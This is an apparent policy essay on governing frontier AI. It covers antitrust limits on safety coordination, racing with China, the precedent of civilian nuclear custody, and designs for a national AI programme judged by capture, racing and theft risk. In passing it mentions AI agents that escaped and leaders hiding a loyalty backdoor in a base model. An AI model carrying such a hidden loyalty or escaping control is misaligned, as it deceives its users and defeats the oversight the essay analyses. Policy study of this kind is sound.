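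Others think that antitrust law already permits developers to cooperate on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 federal policy statement that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the antitrust division, argued that the law protects an agreement to prevent a catastrophe because it increases output in the long run.

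Antitrust law can help safety. A group of carmakers worked together on cleaner engines, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and a former antitrust official, warned that AI developers could face similar charges if they agreed to withhold safety measures. An antitrust exemption would have to be narrow enough to keep such agreements illegal.

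Much of this dispute depends on what the companies want to discuss. If OpenAI told Google how its agents had escaped, existing law would probably suffice. But Amodei's September plan also covered limits on the pace of progress, and Mondaq notes that coordinating release dates or training investment may raise greater concerns. Lehane's comment about conversations doesn't address a joint slowdown.

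Federal agencies could clarify which collaborations between competitors antitrust law allows. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, they have had no general guidelines on this since the outgoing Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024. One proposal would protect research collaborations between companies with up to 25 per cent of the market, but the developers whose agreement matters most might be too large to qualify. New guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but private parties and states could still sue.

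A statute would avoid most of the problem. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 75 days, the companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement, and a newcomer could read the same rule as everyone else. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to slow down, with little preparation. Amodei emphasised coordination and a waiver in September, then legislation in November. A law would still leave the danger of capture. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about making AI trustworthy but nothing about the officials who could stop it.

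### Racing China

An American law could bind every developer in the United States and leave those in China free to continue. In the worked case from Armstrong and colleagues, with no information and full enmity, a race between three American teams and one Chinese team has a 75 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If the three American teams acted as one, the chance would fall to 50 per cent. A domestic agreement would help considerably, but the remaining race would still be dangerous.

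Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans lost 75 days per generation and the Chinese lost none, a nine-month lead would disappear in fewer than four generations. This assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their present speed. Some may depend on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), in which case slower American progress would slow them too.

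Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he would protect the American lead by limiting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and acting against model theft and unauthorised distillation. Mowshowitz thinks that the lead is larger than Amodei allows, and that the United States has enough other ways to restrain China that it can be more cautious. He also wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country, since Amodei should say yes if China is the real obstacle. If he would still refuse, his case against a pause must rest on his belief in AI's benefits and in Anthropic's ability to build it safely.

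The model supports part of Amodei's case for export controls. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, so a leader with a wider gap can take more precautions. But controls may also increase enmity. If they widened the gap from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised *e* from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times took the September proposal as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. If the Chinese government shared this view, it would have little reason to slow down in return.

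President Trump rejected the slowdown too, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His claim is close to the assumption that the first team to finish takes everything, which makes the race in the model so dangerous. If both governments believe it, each will hesitate to restrain its own companies, even if they ask for limits. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. An American ban alone, however, would leave a Chinese laboratory free to build it.

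Any slowdown covering both the United States and China would require each to verify what the other was doing. Evaluators inside American companies could supply some of the evidence, if China trusted them, but China would have to admit comparable inspectors to its own laboratories. The two governments' channel for reporting AI incidents does not let either check whether the other has postponed a training run.

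## Ways to divide a national AI programme, and the nuclear precedent

The United States could divide a national AI programme by function, by duplication or by stage, so that no single person is in charge of everything.

Under division by function, different bodies build, hold, inspect and use a model. For example, the Energy Department might train a model while a separate agency stored the weights and a commission tested them. The armed forces could run the model only with the storage agency's permission. Anyone who wanted to misuse the model would need help from several bodies, but so would anyone with a good and urgent reason to use it.

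In division by duplication, several bodies do the same work. Two departments might each train a frontier model and examine the other's. A bad mistake or a corrupt director in one department would leave the other intact, but each could act without the other's consent.

A country can divide its AI programme by stage, so that one body trains a base model and many companies adapt and sell it. The companies compete with each other but depend on the same supplier.

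The American nuclear weapons programme divided authority by function from 1946. It added duplication in 1952, when the government opened a second design laboratory.

### Civilian custody of the bomb

In 1945 the War Department drafted a bill that would have kept the military closely involved in atomic energy. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, as the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) recounts. The Act put a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of developing, making and holding nuclear weapons. The armed forces would deliver the bombs in a war, but only the president could order the Commission to hand them over.

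The Commission therefore built and held the weapons, and the military's role was to use them. The military could not use bombs it did not possess, so in practice civilian custody left the decision to use them with the president, according to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*.

At a meeting in July 1948, the military asked President Truman for custody of the atomic bombs. It argued that the people who would use the bomb should be familiar with it, and that one command should be responsible for it. Kenneth Royall, the army secretary, added that it made no sense to spend 98 per cent of the atomic budget on weapons if the country was not going to use them. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, already thought the military far too eager to use the bomb. Truman refused the request. In a statement three days after the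 meeting, he said that custody belonged with the civil authorities (Truman Library, 1948).

Civilian custody of the bomb made military training harder. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, explains that the armed forces could not even practise with empty bomb casings, because anyone who looked at one needed a full FBI investigation first. Delay was a smaller problem at first, because in 1947 the United States had nuclear material for 13 bombs but none ready to use, so an attack would have taken weeks to prepare whoever held them. Speed mattered more after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

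Wellerstein suspects that a more casual attitude to atomic strikes in those early years could have been disastrous, especially in a crisis in Europe or Asia. Nobody can prove this, because it concerns wars that did not happen. But civilian custody at least prevented a general from using a bomb before the president had made a decision.

The arrangement lasted only a few years in its original form.

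| Date | Change in custody |
|---|---|
| June 1950 | Truman gives the military 90 bombs without nuclear cores, for training |
| April 1951 | Truman transfers a small number of complete weapons without first consulting the Commission |
| June 1953 | Eisenhower transfers enough cores to match the bombs the military already has |
| April 1956 | Eisenhower orders that the whole stockpile pass to the military automatically in an emergency |
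| 1959 | Eisenhower gives the military full control of all the weapons stationed at dispersed sites |
| 1961 | The Commission has less than 10 per cent of the stockpile |

Wellerstein emphasises that civilian custody ended in steps rather than by a single decision. Each step had a practical reason and made the next one easier to justify. Once the military had the bombs, for example, it had a good argument for holding the cores too, because bombs without cores were useless in an emergency. Later commissioners also resisted less than Lilienthal had. Sealed designs then replaced bombs with removable cores, so the Commission could no longer easily store the cores separately. Wellerstein adds that designers could have kept the cores removable if civilian custody had been the priority.

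The Commission's role also became partly nominal. A June 1956 agreement let it name military officers as its "custodians", according to a chronology attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961), which a White House aide sent to President Kennedy's national security adviser. An officer could then guard a weapon on the Commission's behalf while belonging to the service that wanted to use it.

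The military still needed the president's authority to use the weapons it held, as The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out. But the president could delegate that authority, and from 1957 Eisenhower let some field commanders use nuclear weapons in certain situations without asking him.

The Act's main weakness was that it let the president move weapons "from time to time" as he thought necessary. Civilian custody protected the president from his generals without restraining the president himself. An agency that held a model's weights would have the same weakness if the president could order it to hand over a copy. Congress could require its own approval for any transfer that lasted more than, say, 30 days, but it would also have to forbid repeated shorter transfers that got around the limit.

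### A watchdog with the same goals

Congress oversaw the Commission through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose 18 members came from both houses. The committee had sole jurisdiction over nuclear bills, and the law required the Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The Congressional Research Service reports that the committee insisted on hearing about decisions before officials made them. From 1951, for example, the Commission had to put any plan to share secret atomic data with another country before the committee for 30 days. Congress could block some actions in this way without passing a law until the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.

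The committee stopped the executive from keeping nuclear secrets entirely to itself, but then kept them from the rest of Congress. Stuart Symington served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after he joined the joint committee in 1971. Other members of Congress knew too little to challenge the committee and usually deferred to it.

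The committee's members also shared the Commission's belief in nuclear power, and they often pressed a cautious Commission to expand its programmes faster. John McCone became the Commission's chairman only after assuring the committee that he shared its view of how to run the agency. A committee like this may notice when an agency does too little, but it has no motive to check whether the agency is doing too much.

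This common purpose prevented deadlock. From 1958 to 1977, the House and Senate needed formal negotiations over only four of the Commission's annual bills, and all the negotiators came from the joint committee. Relations with the executive were worst from 1955 to 1958, when a Democratic Congress faced a Republican president, as Levinson and Pildes would expect. But relations calmed after Lewis Strauss, the Commission's combative chairman, left in 1958, even though the same parties still held Congress and the presidency.

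The division also included no independent safety inspector. The Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which critics called a conflict of interest. Congress did not separate these jobs until 1974, when it replaced the Commission with one agency for regulation and another for research. It abolished the joint committee three years later.

In *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, the CIA objected to a proposal for a similar committee to oversee its work. It argued that Congress may investigate an executive department, but that the separation of powers leaves control of the department to the executive. The CIA had an obvious interest in avoiding oversight, but Craig Hosmer, a member of the joint committee, made a related complaint in 1960. He said nobody was quite sure which policies the committee decided and which the Atomic Energy Commission did, so voters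 who disliked a decision could not tell whom to blame.

Secrecy weakened even this powerful committee. Ramey complained in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* (about 1960) that the Defense Department reported only "significant" matters, and only after making its final decision. Ramey worked for the committee, so he was not neutral, but he gave specific examples. The United States had put its warheads on allies' missiles, under an arrangement that required two keys for a launch, and the committee was not officially told until it asked. The department still classified the arrangement as secret after newspapers had published photographs of it. It also tried to keep confidential a report showing that radioactive fallout came down much faster than the Commission had predicted.

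Ramey complained more broadly that officials could leak the secrets that helped them and classify those that did not. An AI programme could likewise publish a safety test in which its model refused to help build a weapon and classify one in which the model agreed. To prevent this, Congress could give more than one committee access to the results and let the inspectors challenge a classification before a judge.

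### The second weapons laboratory

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs. After the Soviet test of 1949, the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence argued for a second laboratory to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb. The Commission resisted, so Teller took his case to the joint committee and the Defense Department until the Commission gave in. The laboratory opened at Livermore, California, on 2 September 1952 and was meant to be a "new ideas" laboratory, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022).

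Once Livermore opened as a second weapons laboratory, it could pursue ideas that Los Alamos rejected. Its first two tests failed. But in 1956 Teller told a naval conference that within five years Livermore could design a one-megaton warhead for a submarine's missile, less than a tenth the size of any existing weapon of that power. Los Alamos National Laboratory acknowledges that he was right.

According to Washington Monthly, historians think the rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore was probably worth the bad feeling because it gave America the hydrogen bomb sooner. This is doubtful because Los Alamos ran the first successful test in 1952, the year Livermore opened, and Livermore's first tests failed a year later. The prospect of a rival may have hurried Los Alamos, but the submarine warhead is much better evidence that competition produced something new.

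The laboratories also checked each other's work. The National Academies report that the laboratories routinely held formal design competitions, and that they reviewed each other more intensively after the United States stopped test explosions in 1992. Reviewers can be wrong, as Livermore was at the end of the Cold War when it advised against building a Los Alamos warhead, the W88, because it thought the design was unsafe. But a government with two opinions can investigate questions that a single laboratory might never have raised.

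The two laboratories followed different strategies, which *Warhead politics* (1995), a thesis on their history, attributes partly to an informal rule against duplicating each other's work and partly to Livermore's position as the second laboratory. Both laboratories depended on the military's demand for weapons, which gave each a reason to propose new ones. The competition that improved designs may therefore also have contributed to the arms race.

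The government had two laboratories design nuclear weapons but gave neither control over their use, so adding the second laboratory did not create a second body that could start a nuclear war. Two AI laboratories that each held and ran their own models would lack this protection.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Custody of a model's weights is harder to take back than custody of a bomb, because weights are a file that can be copied. When the Commission handed over a bomb, it no longer had that bomb, and a count of the stockpile would reveal a missing weapon. An agency that lends the army a copy of a model's weights still has its own, and it cannot easily tell whether the army has deleted the copy afterwards.

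A nuclear explosion is also obvious to everybody and uses up the weapon. But an official could secretly run an AI model thousands of times, to read citizens' messages or plan a political campaign, without using it up. Inspectors of an AI programme would therefore need records of every use as well as a list of who held the weights.

Building and using are easier to separate for a weapon than for an AI model. Los Alamos could design a warhead without using it in war, but a developer has to run a model to train and test it. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. Any organisation that builds frontier models is therefore also a user of them, and it needs an inspector from the start of training.

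The US government began with a monopoly on the bomb. In 1948 it owned all the country's nuclear material and the plants that produced it. Truman hoped to admit private industry later, whereas with AI, private companies came first. Ball, a former White House adviser, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (2026) that frontier AI is both a weapon and a commercial product, and that the country will benefit only if businesses adopt it widely. He doubts that a government project could employ the foreign nationals who make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier developers, or that taxpayers would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for its data centres.

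The closest counterpart to nuclear material is the advanced chip, which is scarce and hard to make. But chips have many harmless uses, and published weights can run on chips that people already own. A government could control the next large training run much more easily than it could control existing models.

### One project or several

In a 2024 analysis for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined how having one Western AGI project instead of several would affect racing, power and information security.

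A single project would end racing between Western companies, although its own teams might still compete. Regulation could also reduce racing without merging the companies. The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling all Western chips might increase the United States' lead, which would give it more time to slow down when AI became dangerous. But China might pool its chips too, or try to delay the Americans by blockading Taiwan. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If its purpose was to beat China, pausing might also be politically difficult.

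Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States is nine months ahead of China. Pooling chips saves it six months, but the new bureaucracy delays it by two, and China saves four by pooling too. The lead is still nine months, even though the United States has given up its competing developers.

A single project would concentrate power partly by limiting who could use advanced AI. Companies with competitors have to sell good models to keep their customers, but a monopoly could keep its best model for itself. Businesses, newspapers and opposition parties would then have much weaker tools than the project and the politicians who control it.

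A government could try to limit these dangers by letting companies sell access to the project's models, or by forbidding the project to lobby or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a very powerful project would respect such limits, and had seen no plan nearly robust enough to ensure that it did. The nuclear record supports their doubt. The share of the nuclear stockpile in civilian custody fell from nearly all to less than a tenth in about a decade, through ordinary orders that the law allowed.

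Hadshar and Davidson lean against centralising because it would concentrate power. They say they could be wrong if the government could protect one project from theft but not several, or if it failed to regulate competing companies. They also put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, at under 10 per cent. Someone who thought it was 50 per cent would have a stronger reason to accept a monopoly that reduced racing. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

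They also reject the view that one project is inevitable. Suppose a frontier model costs $20 billion to train and the whole market is worth $50 billion. Two equal companies would take $25 billion each and make a profit, but three would take less than $17 billion each and make a loss. High costs may therefore leave room for only a few companies, but not necessarily for only one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *Control Plane* quotes, predicted in 2024 that the government project would be a joint venture with AI laboratories and cloud companies. Even if he is right that the government will be involved, it could form separate ventures with several laboratories.

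### The best case for centralising

The case for a single project is strongest if AI progress becomes so fast that the first developer to build AGI gains an advantage nobody else can match. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that such a developer could become a world government in practice. If it were a company, its AI would probably obey its chief executive or its board. Corporate governance was not designed to control political power and has never been tested in that role, whereas democratic governments have long experience of controlling it.

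A government would also probably not let a company become that powerful. If it seized the company during a crisis, it would have no time to agree on checks or involve allies. If it started the project earlier, it could settle who controlled it while nobody yet had overwhelming power. Ending the domestic race would also make a disaster less likely, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. This is a serious argument for anyone who expects very rapid progress.

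But the same note argues that a company is the least likely developer to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over, while a national project has no government above it. The note therefore recommends a project that several democratic countries run together under a temporary agreement that they would have to renegotiate after a set number of years. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, including its population of digital people. The note describes these recommendations as weakly held.

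Suppose the United States had 45 per cent of the votes, its partners had 55 per cent between them, and any change to the model's basic rules needed 60 per cent. Neither side could change the rules alone. However, if the only copy of the weights were in Nevada, an American president could ignore the vote. The partners would need leverage beyond their votes, such as one of the keys that unlock the weights or control over equipment for making chips.

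Ball's objections about foreign staff and private capital matter a lot to people who want the West to move as fast as possible, but less to those who would welcome slower progress if China slowed down too.

### A project that may not sell anything

Hadshar and Davidson suggest keeping a single project weak by limiting it to pretraining models and testing their safety. Private companies would get access to models close to the best available, adapt them and sell the results. In a fuller version, more than five companies would do this, and the law would forbid the project to do anything beyond pretraining and safety testing. The project could not charge customers monopoly prices or spend its profits on politics, and no other Western developer would be racing to train a larger model.

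The project's leaders could still seize control, with or without the president. They would have the best model before anyone else. To test it properly, they would have to turn the raw model into a working system, and they might also use it in their own research. A ban on sales would limit their income, but they could stage a coup without customers. They could also hide a loyalty in the base model, which every company would then unknowingly pass on to its users.

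Who else could act alone depends on where the weights are kept. If each company received a copy, any of them could remove the model's safeguards or publish the weights. If the companies had to adapt the model on the project's own computers, none could publish the weights, but the project could cut off a company that criticised it. The government could avoid both problems by giving the weights to a separate agency required to serve every company on equal terms. This would divide the programme by function as well as by stage.

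The law would also have to define "close to the best". Hadshar and Davidson propose a similar rule for a leading private developer, which would have to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. The rivals would be a year behind if effective computing power grew tenfold each year, but only a month behind if AI research made it grow tenfold each month. The rule would limit the gap in capability however fast progress became, but in a period of rapid progress somebody would have to enforce it almost weekly.

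### Many performers, one funder

A government could instead pay several organisations to build frontier models and leave the work to them. The nuclear programme came close to this. According to Truman's 1948 statement, a government agency oversaw the programme, while leading companies and research organisations operated the plants and laboratories under contract. The AI version would keep several teams of experts, each able to find faults in the others' models.

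Whoever controlled the funding could still seize control of the whole programme. Suppose a developer spends $8 billion a year and earns $10 billion, of which $9 billion comes from the government. If it refuses an improper order and loses its contract, its income falls to $1 billion and it must close. If only $3 billion comes from the government, its income falls to $7 billion and it can survive by cutting its spending by an eighth. Five developers are therefore much less independent than they appear if they depend on one official for nearly all their income.

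The United States has already seen some of this pressure. Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* (2026) argues that federal procurement has become the government's main way of regulating advanced AI, because Congress has passed no comprehensive law. It warns that the government can exclude a company from federal contracts and call it a security risk for keeping explicit civilian safeguards. Congress could reduce the funder's power by fixing each developer's payments for several years and requiring the funder to prove a breach before stopping them. But this would also make it harder for the funder to discipline a careless developer.

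Any developer that held its own weights could act alone by publishing them or running a dangerous test. The government could prevent much of this by owning the computers and holding the weights itself, as it owned the nuclear plants, but this would give the funder even more power.

The effect on racing would depend on the contracts. If the funder gave all of next year's money to whoever built the most capable model first, it would create the kind of race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. If it gave each developer a different task and made payment depend on passing safety tests, they would have less reason to hurry. The informal rule against duplication at Los Alamos and Livermore worked somewhat like this, although it also reduced the number of people who could check any piece of work.

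### More sites or a richer target

Duplicate projects make theft easier in one respect, because a thief who wants a frontier model can try more than one. A single project needs fewer security systems and could have the government's best protection. But it is a more valuable target, and a rival state might attack it harder and sooner.

Suppose four developers hold similar models, and spies make two serious attempts a year to steal each developer's model. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is about 15 per cent. A single project with better security might cut the chance for each attempt to 1 per cent. If the spies still made eight attempts, the risk would fall to about 8 per cent. But if the larger prize led them to make 20, it would rise to 18 per cent. In this example, centralising stops reducing the risk when the number of attempts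 slightly more than doubles.

The comparison also depends on what the thieves want. If one of the four developers is far ahead, a rival state gains little by robbing the others, so their weaker defences matter less. A criminal who only needs a model that can attack hospitals might be satisfied with a model from any of the four. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think that centralising is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources to break into a single project and would have an even stronger motive to do so.

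A merged project would also still have the original companies' staff, and a very large one could have more employees to bribe and more buildings to guard than the separate companies would have had. The government could instead provide security for several companies or require them to meet a high security standard. This would cost more than protecting one site, but the extra expense might well be reasonable for keeping independent developers.

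Dividing an AI programme by function need not make its models easier to steal. Inspectors can test a model at the builder's site without taking a copy. If one agency stores the encrypted weights and another stores the key, a thief has to steal both. If each theft had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the thief would get a usable model 0.25 per cent of the time. The protection is weaker while the model is running, because the computers have to decrypt the weights to use them.

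Tighter security usually means more secrecy, which Truman called "a handicap to productivity" in research. Secrecy also hinders oversight, as the Defense Department's treatment of the joint committee showed. Security that makes an AI programme very hard for China to steal from could make it equally hard for Congress to understand.

### Security that distributes power

After the Hugging Face attack, Leicht argued in *Locked Down* (2026) that governments will inevitably tighten their control over frontier AI because the security risks are real. He expects this to happen without a grand plan. Officials ask to take part in security decisions, and developers agree, partly because their own products alarm them and partly because they fear something worse. The government often reverses half of a new restriction, but some of it usually remains. Civilian custody of nuclear weapons ended through a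 similar series of small steps.

Leicht thinks such control could become permanent. Frontier AI depends on large data centres and huge investments, which a government can control more easily than it could control encryption software in the 1990s. A government could also use its own AI to watch other developers, monitor how they use advanced chips and stay ahead of them. Competition has weakened government control over many earlier technologies, but in this case it might never do so.

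He supports security measures that divide power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outside organisations. For example, an intelligence agency could try to break into a developer's systems, a civilian agency could set the security standard, and an outside auditor could check the repairs. Committees in both houses of Congress would see all the results. The intelligence agency would contribute its skill at finding weaknesses without gaining the power to decide who may use a model.

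Leicht may be too confident that tighter control is inevitable, since President Trump has repeatedly rejected restrictions on AI companies. But Leicht's advice does not depend on that prediction. If control never tightens, a law that divides it will have done little harm. If an emergency does lead the government to take charge of frontier AI, Congress will have trouble writing such a law within days. The joint committee's history suggests that it also matters who fills these bodies, because an intelligence agency, a civilian regulator and a committee that all want to beat China whatever the risk would probably approve the same mistakes.

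The table compares six designs. The entries are judgements about how each would work in practice, and a badly run version of any design could be much worse.

| Design | Capture | Racing | Unilateral action | Deadlock | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several private developers | Harder, because a faction must control several companies | High | High, because any developer can train or release a model | Low | Several sites to defend |
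| One government project that does everything | Easiest, because one leader is enough | Low at home, unclear with China | High for its leaders, low for others | Low | One site, but a richer target |
| One project divided by function | Harder, if different people choose the head of each body | Low at home, unclear with China | Low, if no body can run the model alone | High | Low for stored weights, if one body holds the key |
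| Pretraining project with many sellers | Easy at the base model | Low in pretraining, some among sellers | High if sellers hold the weights, otherwise low for them | Low, but every seller depends on the project | One rich target, or many sites if sellers hold the weights |
| One funder with many performers | Easy through the budget | Depends on how the funder awards contracts | High if performers hold the weights | Low | Several sites to defend |
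| One project run by several democracies | Harder, if no government can unlock the weights alone | Low among members, perhaps higher with outsiders | Low, unless the host country seizes the weights | High | One very rich target, with staff from many countries |
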